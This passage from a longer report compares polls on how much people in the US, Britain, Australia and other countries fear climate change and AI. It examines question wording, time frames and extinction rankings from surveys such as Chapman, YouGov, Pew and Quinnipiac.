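| AXA | Next five to ten years | Climate change | Second to none in any generation | Second |

Climate change ranks first in the survey with the longest time horizon, and AI ranks high in both surveys about coming years. Prices affect people now, whereas most people expect the worst harm from a hotter climate or more capable AI to come later. A person can therefore consistently name prices as today's main problem and climate change as the main risk of the next decade.

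Answers depend on the place named in the question as well as the time frame. Gallup and Ipsos ask about problems in "your country", while AXA asks about the impact on society. Someone may consider climate change very dangerous but not think of it as a problem of their own country in particular. In the wording experiment by Yeager and colleagues, asking about the world instead of the country raised the share of environmental answers by more than asking about the future instead of today did. Some of the apparent effect of the time frame in the table could therefore come from the change of place.

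The surveys in the table also cover different countries and use different lists, so they can't replace an experiment. A better comparison would give the same people one list and vary only the period. The World Economic Forum did something like this for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), asking over 1,300 experts about risks in 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036. But experts are a poor guide to public opinion here, since AXA's experts and the public disagree about which of the two risks comes first.

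It makes sense to explain pessimism with a ranking of worries about the same period. Gallup's finding that fewer Americans expect a good life concerns roughly the next five years. Public First's poll covers that period, but people's worries in it also include inflation and war, so it doesn't single out climate change or AI as the cause. It also combines 15 countries, and Americans' worries may differ from the average. AXA's survey covers a longer period, which is closer to that of questions about the next generation. In it, 46% of people thought that younger generations would have a lower quality of life than their own. Climate change and AI are more plausible reasons for that expectation than for pessimism about the next few years, but AXA's rankings don't show whether the people who hold it put those risks first.

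### Problems missing from the list

Experts ranked social fragmentation seventh in Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), the first year AXA included it in the list. Many of them had presumably worried about it the year before, when it wasn't an option. They may have chosen the closest option instead, such as social tensions, making that look more important than it was. Similarly, if a list leaves out AI, people who fear it may choose unemployment or cyberattacks.

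Splitting a problem into several items can hide how many people worry about it almost as much as leaving it out. Ipsos lists inflation, unemployment, and poverty and social inequality separately, and all three were in its top five in June. If they had been a single item called "the economy", the share choosing it might have been anywhere from 32%, if the same people chose all three, to 90%, if nobody chose more than one. Either extreme is unlikely, but the combined figure would almost certainly have been well ahead of crime. AXA's list has the opposite problem, because it combines AI and big data in one item, which some people may have chosen because they worry about their privacy.

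AI's absence from Gallup's categories is slightly better evidence of low concern than its absence from a list, because people could have named it and apparently few did, at least outside North America. AXA's survey is more useful for judging change, since AI was on the list in both 2025 and 2026, and the public ranked it five places higher in 2026. But a change in rank can exaggerate the change in concern. If the risks ranked second to seventh in 2025 had similar scores, a fairly small rise in concern about AI would have been enough to move it up five places.

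## How afraid people say they are of each risk

Surveys with a separate question about each risk also count people who fear AI or climate change but fear something else more. The main American example is the Survey of American Fears, which Chapman University in California has run every year since 2014 except 2020. After the university released its 2026 results in October, Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that Americans were more afraid of AI than of climate change, a claim the survey only partly supports.

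### How Chapman measures fear

Chapman University's survey of American fears usually questions between 1,000 and 1,200 adults, according to *American's Top Fears 2025* (Chapman University, 2025). *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) states that the research firm SSRS questioned 1,015 people online between 24 March and 8 April 2025. SSRS had recruited its panel at random, mostly by postal address, rather than relying on volunteers, but the sample includes only panel members who answer in English. The margin of error is 3.6 percentage points.

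For each item, people say whether they are "very afraid", "afraid", "slightly afraid" or "not afraid". Chapman ranks the items by how many people give either of the first two answers, so someone who is slightly afraid of climate change counts the same as someone who isn't afraid of it at all.

Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) contains 67 items, and the percentages of Americans afraid of each add up to about 2,650%, so the average American was afraid of roughly 26 of them. Being afraid of something is different from thinking it serious or likely. More people were afraid of sharks (35.2%) than of dying (28.6%), though hardly anyone can have thought sharks were the greater danger.

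### AI and climate change from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 neither AI nor climate change was near the top of Americans' fears. McLaughlin (2023), in *Survey*, reports that about 60% of Americans feared corrupt government officials, followed by economic collapse, Russian nuclear weapons and another world war. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) has one item on AI (workers losing their jobs to it) and two on climate change (in general and where the respondent lives). The 2025 list has the same three items. In 2026 Chapman also asked about other harms from AI.

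| Afraid or very afraid of … | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI harming the political process | no item | no item | 51.9% (3rd) |
| AI hurting the economy | no item | no item | almost half (7th) |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8% (24th) | 49.2% (17th) | top 25, just behind climate change |
| Global warming and climate change | 47.7% (21st) | 48.8% (18th) | just ahead of AI replacing people |
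| Climate change where I live | 38.4% (36th) | 41.5% (34th) | – |

Fear of AI replacing workers rose seven places in the ranking between 2024 and 2025, although the share of people reporting it rose only 2.4 percentage points. With about 1,000 people in each survey, changes of less than about five points could easily be due to chance, including this one and the small rises in the two climate items. In 2025, the AI item was 0.4 points ahead of the general climate item, or about four of the 1,015 respondents.

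Some other fears changed by more than that. According to Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025), fear of a devastating wildfire rose by 7.4 points and fear of economic collapse by 6.8. Yet fear of not having enough money for the future fell slightly, another case of people becoming gloomier about the country but not about themselves. Fear of illegal immigration fell by 10.5 points and fear of gun restrictions by 6.6, probably because Donald Trump's return to office reassured Republicans.

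The largest rises on the list probably don't reflect greater fear. Fear of being unemployed went up by 14.5 points and fear of being unable to pay off college debt by 20.9. In 2025 people could answer that these items didn't apply to them, and if Chapman left those people out of the calculation, the percentages would rise even if nobody had become more afraid. The rise in fear of unemployment is therefore probably not strong evidence that AI was already frightening workers.

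2025 was also the year Gallup recorded its lowest share of Americans expecting a good life in five years. If climate change or AI had driven that drop, fear of it would probably have risen clearly in the Chapman survey, but neither fear did. Fear of economic collapse fits the drop better. However, Chapman interviewed people in the spring, while Gallup's figure covers the whole year.

### What the 2026 ranking leaves out

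The table's 2026 percentages come from press reports. The Greek news site Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026) gives 51.9% for worry about AI's effects but doesn't specify the survey item. The figure is almost certainly for the item on political effects, because pressetext's *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI* gives more than half for that item and almost half for the one on economic effects.

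AI ranked third in 2026 partly because other fears had fallen. Its score of 51.9% would have ranked only 13th in 2025, when 14 items scored above 50%. At most six did in 2026, since the seventh-ranked item was below 50%.

Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting*, emphasizes that AI now ranks above a loved one becoming seriously ill. But 58.9% of Americans feared a loved one's serious illness in 2025, and for that fear to rank below AI in 2026, the share must have fallen by at least seven points, to below 51.9%. That drop would have occurred whatever people thought of AI. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, warned that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story", since many fears had declined, including those of air pollution and terrorist attacks.

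It isn't clear why so many of the highest scores fell. Americans may have become less fearful, or the longer set of AI questions may have changed how they answered the other questions. If fear did fall, that is some evidence against the idea that fears of particular risks drive pessimism, because Americans were less hopeful about the coming year in Pew's 2026 survey than in its 2025 one.

### Do Americans fear AI more than climate change?

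In the spring of 2026, more Americans said they were afraid of AI harming politics or the economy than of climate change. The gap is probably modest, because scores in this part of the ranking of fears are close together. In 2025, about eight points separated the seventh most common fear from the 23rd.

The figures don't show that fear of AI has grown. The two AI items that entered the top ten in 2026 were not on the survey's list in 2025, and they might have ranked just as high then. Marketplace also mentions items on AI harming personal relationships and the environment, which brings the number of AI items to at least five. That gives AI more chances to rank high than climate change, which has two.

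The AI item about work is the only one on the list in all three years, so it offers the fairest comparison over time. It was 0.9 points behind the general climate item in 2024, 0.4 points ahead in 2025 and just behind again in 2026. By this measure, Americans have been about equally afraid of AI and climate change throughout. Climate change seems to have slipped from 18th place to the low twenties, but three new AI items apparently rank above it, which would be enough to push it down to 21st.

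The AI items also name what AI would damage, and Americans were already afraid for some of those things. In 2025, 69.1% feared corrupt officials and 58.2% feared economic collapse. Someone who is afraid for the economy may well say yes to "AI hurting the economy" without having thought much about AI. The general climate item names no particular damage, and more people might say they were afraid if Chapman asked about climate change hurting the economy.

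Naming a specific harm doesn't always raise the share of people who say they are afraid, though. In 2025 fewer people were afraid of a devastating drought (39.0%) or flood (35.6%) than of climate change in general, while more were afraid of polluted drinking water (54.5%). This may be because everyone drinks water, while many Americans live where a flood is unlikely. Damage to politics or the economy is more like polluted water, since people can't avoid it by living somewhere else.

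The comparison between AI and climate change depends heavily on which climate item is used. In 2025, the share afraid of AI replacing workers was 7.7 points higher than the share afraid of climate change "where I live", but level with the share afraid of climate change in general. The local item concerns the respondent's own surroundings, whereas the AI item concerns "people in the workforce", who may be strangers. The same effect appears for terrorism. In 2025, 49.9% were afraid of a terrorist attack, but only 42.0% of being a victim of terrorism. Both gaps were slightly larger in 2024, at 8.4 points for AI and local climate change and 9.4 points for the two terrorism items.

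The questionnaire also lists the items in different groups. Rapoport and colleagues show that in 2025 people rated AI alongside cyberterrorism and the tracking of personal data, global warming alongside pollution, and local climate change alongside earthquakes and hurricanes. People may partly judge an item against the others in its group. A better test would ask a random half of the sample about "AI" and "climate change" without naming a harm, and the other half about the same harm caused by each.

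So the change in rank supports a narrower claim than the headline. A large share of Americans fear AI's possible effects on politics and the economy, and Christopher Bader, who founded the survey, reasonably concludes that their worries go well beyond jobs. We don't know whether these fears are new. The interviews took place before local opposition to data centres hardened, as Marketplace points out, so fear of AI may have risen since.

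People who used AI a lot were less afraid of it. David Brancaccio of Marketplace couldn't tell whether familiarity makes people trust AI or whether people who like technology are quicker to use it. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because concern about AI in Pew's surveys has stayed about the same since 2023 while many more people have started using it.

### Five threats in 25 countries

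Rating questions from other countries provide more evidence about climate change than about AI. *International Opinion on Global Threats* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) covers Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries in early 2025, with 3,605 people in the United States and 28,333 elsewhere. People rated each of five problems, which did not include AI, as a major threat to their country, a minor threat or not a threat.

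| Threat | Median share calling it a major threat | Countries where it came first |
|---|---|---|
| False information online | 72% | 7 |
| Condition of the global economy | 70% | 2 |
| Terrorism | 69% | 4 |
| Climate change | 67% | 0 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 60% | 3 |

Majorities called climate change a major threat in every country surveyed except Israel, Nigeria and the United States, but it did not rank first alone in any country. The median share who called it a major threat was only five percentage points below the highest median for any threat. Infectious disease had a lower median than climate change but ranked first in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

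Some people may have had AI in mind when they rated false information online, since AI makes convincing fake pictures and articles easy to produce. If so, one would expect concern to have risen widely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Pew had asked the same question in 16 of the countries earlier that year, and concern had not changed significantly in ten of them when it asked again. Concern had risen by 20 points in Poland, but Pew had switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews there.

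The share of people who see climate change as a major threat has grown since 2013, for example by 24 percentage points in France and 18 in Britain. More recently it has fallen in many rich countries. In Greece, Italy and the Netherlands, it was 11 points lower in 2025 than in 2022. Concern about the global economy has risen in 21 countries since 2017. It rose by 38 points in Germany, where people have also become much more pessimistic about children's financial prospects.

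This further supports an economic explanation of the gloom, but rating the global economy as a threat may partly measure economic pessimism itself, so the two would be expected to go together. In 23 of the 25 countries, people who thought their own economy was doing badly were more likely to call the global economy a major threat. In the United States, 70% of them did, compared with 42% of those who thought the American economy was in good shape.

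People can also see several major threats and still be hopeful. About nine in ten Indonesians called terrorism a major threat and 86% said the same of infectious disease, yet most Indonesians expect children to be better off than their parents. A median of 79% in middle-income countries called terrorism a major threat, compared with 60% in rich countries. For the global economy, the medians were 75% and 65%. But Pew finds that people in rich countries are more pessimistic about the next generation, so high threat ratings alone can't explain the difference in pessimism.

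Politics also affects which threats people take seriously. In the United States, 84% of liberals and 20% of conservatives called climate change a major threat. In Australia, 47% of people on the right and 20% on the left said the same of terrorism. General gloom may raise all the ratings within each political group, but it can't explain why the left rated climate change higher while the right rated terrorism higher.

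The surveys also allow a rough check of the finite pool of worry hypothesis. In nine rich countries, the share who saw infectious disease as a major threat fell from 74% in 2020 to 61% in 2022 and 50% in 2025. If fear of disease had been crowding out other worries, worry about the climate should have risen as that fear declined. Instead, it fell in many rich countries after 2022. This is only mild evidence against the hypothesis, because other worries, above all about the economy, could have replaced the fear of disease.

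### Australians' ratings of climate change and AI

The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, also asks people to rate threats separately. For *Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026), it surveyed 2,013 adults between 2 and 15 March 2026. They rated 13 possible threats to Australia's vital interests over the next ten years as critical, important but not critical, or not important. Cyberattacks from other countries came first, with 62% calling them critical, followed by a severe downturn in the global economy at 60%. Climate change was joint ninth at 49%, down five points in a year. The share who called it not important, 18%, was the highest for any of the 13 threats.

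AI wasn't among the 13 threats. The institute asked about it separately, and 64% of Australians said its potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, while 34% said the reverse. This doesn't show that Australians fear AI more than climate change, which 49% called a critical threat, because the questions differed. The AI question offered no middle answer and didn't ask whether AI threatens the country. The climate question offered three answers, and the 49% includes only people who chose the strongest. Adding those who called climate change important but not critical would raise the figure to 81%, above the figure for AI.

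The trends are more informative, because each question can be compared with itself.

| Share of Australians who … | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| say AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 52% | – | 64% |
| call global warming a serious and pressing problem that needs action now, even at significant cost | 57% | 51% | 49% |
| are pessimistic about Australia's economic performance over the next five years | 42% | 47% | 59% |
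| feel unsafe or very unsafe about world events | 37% | 49% | 53% |

Australians became more wary of AI and less insistent on climate action while their general outlook worsened. Fewer also called climate change a critical threat. The weaker demand for action may reflect costs as much as concern, since people can worry about warming and still be unwilling to pay for action when prices are high, but the question about threats doesn't mention money. Growing fear of climate change therefore can't explain why Australians have become gloomier since 2024.

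AI fits the trend better, and the 12-point rise holds across age groups, education levels and incomes. But most of the increase in economic pessimism came in the last year, and the attack on Iran and soaring energy prices are a more obvious reason for it. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, two days before the interviews began, and energy prices were soaring during the interviews. The rise in feeling unsafe came mostly between 2024 and 2025, when the institute did not ask about AI.

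## What people think could end humanity

People can fear AI or climate change without thinking either could wipe out humanity, so pollsters use extinction questions, which ask what could end humanity or how likely that is. In every poll that compared several causes, more people chose climate change than AI, and nuclear war usually ranked above both. But when asked only about AI, most Americans now call it a possible threat to human survival.

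The results depend heavily on when each poll was taken. The share of Britons who named nuclear war rose by 18 percentage points within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the share who named AI more than doubled over the next 15 months.

### Britain before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Since 2016 the polling company YouGov has asked Britons which causes on a list are "the most likely to cause human extinction", letting them select up to three. In 2016, 38% selected nuclear war, 31% climate change, 27% a pandemic and 26% a meteor strike. Only 5% selected robots or AI, which are a single option on the list (YouGov, 2023).

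By January 2022, 43% of people selected nuclear war and 42% selected climate change in a survey of 1,747 adults by YouGov (2022). The share selecting climate change had risen 11 points since 2016. The share selecting a pandemic had risen only from 27% to 30% despite Covid-19, perhaps because people had just seen humanity survive one. AI was selected by 7%, the same share as a solar flare, compared with 16% for the bees dying out.

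Russia invaded Ukraine a month later. When YouGov repeated the question, 61% selected nuclear war, while climate change stayed at 41% and AI at 7%. In January people had selected only about two causes each, so many could add nuclear war without dropping another. The steady figures for climate change and AI are mild evidence against the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which predicts that a new fear will push out old ones. The question is only a rough test, because people were judging what is likely and may not have been worrying about any of it.

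A cause can get a high share on this question even if few people expect extinction. In January 2022, 23% of YouGov's sample said that humans would never die out, and another 27% didn't know how long it would take. When YouGov then asked for the most likely causes, only 14% answered "don't know", so at least 36% of the sample chose causes for an event they didn't expect or couldn't date. Only 9% thought extinction was likely in their lifetime.

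The result also depends on how YouGov groups the causes. Just before showing the list, it asked whether extinction was more likely to come from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. 51% chose an environmental cause and 27% chose technology. Nuclear war still came first on the list, probably because people who blamed the environment split their choices among warming, asteroids, volcanoes and bees.

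### Nine causes in April 2023

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

An earlier question in that poll had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people, in which the question about the letter came later and people could first say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned. This time YouGov also asked about eight other causes.

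| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

Among possible causes of human extinction, AI ranked fifth for concern but seventh for likelihood, with 44% of people calling it at least somewhat likely. People can think a cause is likely without being concerned about it. For example, 62% thought an act of God was likely, but only 42% were concerned about one, presumably because some believers don't dread it.

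One in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion, and 17% were not concerned about any. If concern about each cause were unrelated to concern about the others, the percentages in the table imply that fewer than one person in 1,000 would be concerned about all nine, and about three in 1,000 about none. So people who say they are concerned about one cause tend to say the same about others. The reason could be a generally gloomy outlook, as the outlook-first account predicts, or just a habit of agreeing with whatever the pollster suggests.

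In early 2023, people who often used AI tools were more concerned about AI ending humanity (63%) than people who never used them (37%). Age may explain much of this difference, because frequent users were probably younger and YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. In 2026, Chapman University found the reverse for fear of AI, which was lower among frequent users.

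### How naming a cause raises concern

Before mentioning any cause in the second poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Oddly, at least 23% of the sample must therefore have been concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity after saying they were not concerned about humanity ending.

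YouGov concludes that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. It calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. A named cause is probably easier to picture than the abstract "end of the human race." Most people, for example, have seen films of nuclear explosions.

Everyone answered the general question first, so some people may have become more concerned just because the poll kept them thinking about extinction. YouGov could check this by asking a random half of the sample about the causes first. The three-point difference between the AI question and the general question could easily be due to chance, but the difference for nuclear weapons was far too large for that.

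If YouGov is right, every figure for a named cause, climate change as much as AI, overstates how many people would express concern without a prompt. The order of the causes is more reliable than the percentages if the poll names all of them, because the prompts raise every figure. A poll that names only AI would raise only the figure for AI. The general question may understate concern, because people who can't immediately think of anything that would end humanity may say they aren't concerned. Neither 43% nor 66% is therefore the true level of concern about extinction.

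### One likeliest cause

In the same month, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. From 2,444 responses, it estimated that 42% of US adults would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, the lowest share of the five named causes. Climate change came second, with 27% according to a table that a reader posted below the study.

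In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity, but only 4% thought it was the most likely cause. These results are compatible because a question that allows only one answer doesn't show how many people rank AI second.

Rethink Priorities also points out that "concerned" is ambiguous. People may mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Rethink Priorities therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. A fear that people seldom think about could still affect their answers to questions about the future, but it is less likely to explain a lasting low mood.

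The time frame also made a large difference. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov's 44% came from a question with no time limit, so it may include people who were thinking of the distant future. Among Rethink Priorities' respondents, daily worry about AI was more closely related to expecting it to do more harm than good than to expecting extinction. This may be because harms such as losing a job are easier to imagine than extinction, and people may feel they can do something about them.

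### AI's rise on the British list

AI's share on the British list jumped in 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a statement about the danger of extinction from AI. The statement, signed by senior figures in the field, put that danger on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

| Britons selecting … | 2016 | January 2022 | After the invasion, 2022 | 2023 |
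|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | about the same | 29% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 7% | 17% |

AI was the only cause that more people named after the invasion poll, but the share expecting extinction in their lifetime did not rise. If the new fear of AI had made Britons gloomier about humanity's survival, that share should have risen. It seems more likely that some people changed their minds about what might end humanity without expecting it to happen sooner. In a separate YouGov survey, only 17% said that when they thought about AI, its apocalyptic potential came to mind first, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

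YouGov also asked whether the government should prepare for each threat. The share wanting contingency plans for robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. The 2023 figure was still well below those for nuclear war (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%). Wanting a plan doesn't show much fear, though. In January 2022, 72% wanted one for the bees dying out, but few thought that would end humanity.

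### Answers without a list

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss used an open question for *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), asking 1,452 British adults to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked them by hand. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI.

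Climate change came first here only because the researchers counted war in general separately from nuclear weapons. Together, war and weapons of mass destruction came to 75%, ahead of climate change and other environmental problems at 65%.

About nine in ten people named three causes, whereas most respondents to YouGov's 2023 poll seem to have selected two. Extra answers should raise the share for most causes, and climate change was 20 points higher than on YouGov's list. But AI's share was about half as large, at 9% instead of 17%. The different sample, the later date or the 100-year limit could explain part of the drop in AI's share, but the most obvious explanation is that AI did not come to mind until a pollster mentioned it. Elsey and Moss also suggest that some people may think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

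Other open questions gave similar results. Elsey and Moss cite surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people included AI among their top three causes. People who don't mention AI unprompted may still take the danger seriously when asked about it. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%.

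Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI. They were also less likely to mention climate change, so they may have had an answer left for something less obvious, such as AI. The US single-choice study has a similar pattern, with 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats choosing AI. Limiting the number of answers can therefore make one group look more afraid of AI when the groups really differ on climate change.

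### The 2025 rankings

British fear of nuclear war was still high almost three years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. YouGov polled 2,225 adults on 20–21 January 2025 about the likely causes of human extinction (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament reported that 62% of Britons considered nuclear war the most likely cause. But respondents could choose up to three causes, so many of those who chose nuclear war may have thought another cause more likely. Shawcroft, in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, then rounded the 62% up to two thirds.

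YouGov asked Americans the same question twice in 2025. It first asked in August, in a survey about AI, before the other published questions about AI. It asked again in September in *The Rapture* (2025), a poll that followed predictions that God would take believers up to heaven on 23 September. There the question came after ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world.

| Americans selecting … | August 2025 | September 2025 |
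|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% |

AI dropped from fifth place to seventh in six weeks. The earlier questions about religion may have drawn attention away from it, but a four-point change is also about as large as chance alone could produce in samples of 1,100. In both polls, about a third of Americans selected climate change and less than half as many selected AI.

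Democrats and Republicans differed far more on climate change than on nuclear war. In September, 59% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans selected climate change, while 53% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans selected nuclear war. In August, more Republicans selected AI (18%) than climate change (12%), but in September the two were about level, with AI at 9% and climate change at 11%. Each sample had fewer than 300 Republicans, so it isn't clear which of the two they fear more. Climate change's national lead over AI comes mostly from Democrats.

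In the September poll, 52% of people felt neither scared nor excited when they thought about the end of the world. Another 17% felt more scared than excited, 9% felt more excited than scared, and 22% felt both equally. So even people who can readily name likely causes of extinction may not be gloomy about it.

### The polls of September 2026

No pollster seems to have published a ranking of extinction causes since then, but two polls in September 2026 asked Americans whether AI threatens humanity. The subject was getting heavy news coverage at the time. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the days before the first poll, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down together.

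In the first poll, Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for the news organisation Politico between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Press reports say the question was about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but they do not give its full wording.

| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share of Americans |
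|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Very small or none | 22% |

The first three answers add up to 63%, reported as about two thirds, but they cover very different opinions. Someone who sees a moderate risk may well expect humanity to survive, and even someone who answered "almost certain" may mean only that AI *could* destroy humanity, not that it will. Landymore's headline also goes further than the poll, which measured how large people thought the risk was, not whether they were terrified.

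Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". "Could potentially threaten" is a weak claim, so it is easy to agree with. The latest warnings do not seem to have changed people's general view of AI, as 53% of respondents expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

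Both questions are about AI alone, so they show that many people are concerned about it but not whether it worries them more than nuclear war or climate change. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 52% about climate change. If Quinnipiac had asked about those threats in the same mild wording, the figure for either might have been above 73%. Naming a cause also raises the share of people who say they are concerned about it, and only AI is named in these questions.

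The 27-point gap between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't measure how much concern has grown either, because YouGov asked a different question, whether AI *will* end the human race. YouGov's own figures are a better guide. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless concern rose even more among moderates, the overall increase must be below 19 points.

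Liberals and conservatives have seen the same advances in AI, so the technology alone doesn't explain why only liberals became more concerned. Democrats' optimism about their own lives also fell far more than Republicans' in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to office. Fear of AI could have contributed to that fall. But liberals who were already unhappy about the country's direction may also have become more pessimistic about AI, particularly as Trump was dismissing its dangers. The political gap is smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

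AI might well rank higher in a new list of causes than it did in September 2025, but other fears have probably grown too. In March 2026, after the war with Iran began, YouGov found that 53% of Britons thought another world war was likely within five to ten years, up 12 points in less than a year. The British polls of 2022 show how quickly a single event can raise the share of people who name one cause. In a discussion of AI polling for The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make AI a prominent concern for the public.

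A new ranking would also need clearer options. YouGov's only AI option is "robots / artificial intelligence", which suggests machines acting by themselves. In a Quinnipiac poll, however, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents causing harm on their own. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might select "a pandemic", and someone who fears AI in control of missiles might select "nuclear war". YouGov's list could therefore understate how many people think AI will play a part in the end of humanity.

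## Why people fear climate change and AI

People who worry about climate change mostly fear for the rest of the world, and many doubt that governments will do enough about it. Worries about AI are more varied and more personal, with privacy and jobs among the most common. Pollsters rarely ask people for their reasons, so most of the evidence comes from questions about which harms people expect and whom they trust to prevent them.

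### Climate change as a danger to others

In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,126 American citizens how much harm climate change would do over the next 50 years. Of these, 41% expected a large amount of harm to the world, 34% to the United States, 21% to their local community and 16% to themselves. Even among adults under 30, only 22% expected a large amount of harm to themselves, so the low personal figure is not fully explained by older people, who may think they will die before the worst arrives.

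The figure is low even though extreme weather is a common experience. In a July 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 94% of Americans reported extreme weather in their community in the past year. Labow (2026) reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* that most thought climate change had contributed to it. A third had seen their home insurance costs rise because of such weather, and a quarter had considered moving to avoid it. Many people seem to think they can cope with these effects, and to expect serious disasters to happen elsewhere.

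More than half of YouGov's respondents thought climate change was likely to flood cities permanently, displace masses of people or seriously damage the global economy, and a quarter thought it was likely to cause human extinction. At least 9% of the sample must have thought extinction likely without expecting great harm to themselves, presumably because they expected it to be more than 50 years away.

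This kind of worry could make someone gloomy about the world, but it is unlikely to explain Gallup's record low, which is about people's own lives.

### Doubts that governments will act

In a YouGov survey, only 9% of Americans said it was too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change, while 40% said the world could still avoid them but only with drastic changes. Many people doubt that those changes will come. In March 2026, Pew asked 3,524 adults whether countries, including the United States, would together do enough, and only about a quarter thought so. Kennedy and Pula (2026) report in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* that Democrats were almost evenly split in 2022, with 51% saying countries would not do enough, but that 69% said so by 2026.

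Democrats' beliefs about the climate itself hardly changed over those four years. In 2022, 77% said human activity was the main cause of warming, and 75% said so in 2026. Their new pessimism is therefore mostly about politics. Kennedy and Pula note that it grew while the Trump administration was leaving international climate agreements and weakening limits on emissions.

People also see little that they can do themselves. Among the three-quarters of Americans who say climate change is doing at least some harm in the country, about seven in ten say the federal government and large companies could do a lot to reduce its effects, but no more than half say the same of ordinary Americans. Only 20% think new technology is very likely to solve most of the problems over the next 30 years, while 50% think major changes to everyday life will very likely be necessary. Some of the pessimism about climate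 change may therefore be about having to make those changes, such as giving up a car, as well as about effects such as hotter summers.

### What people expect AI to damage

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the most detailed list of harms that people expect from AI. In two surveys in 2026, it asked Americans how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Nine of those areas appear below.

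| Effect of AI on … | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 51% | 12% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% |
| Mental health and well-being | 48% | 17% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 29% |
| The economy | 38% | 19% |
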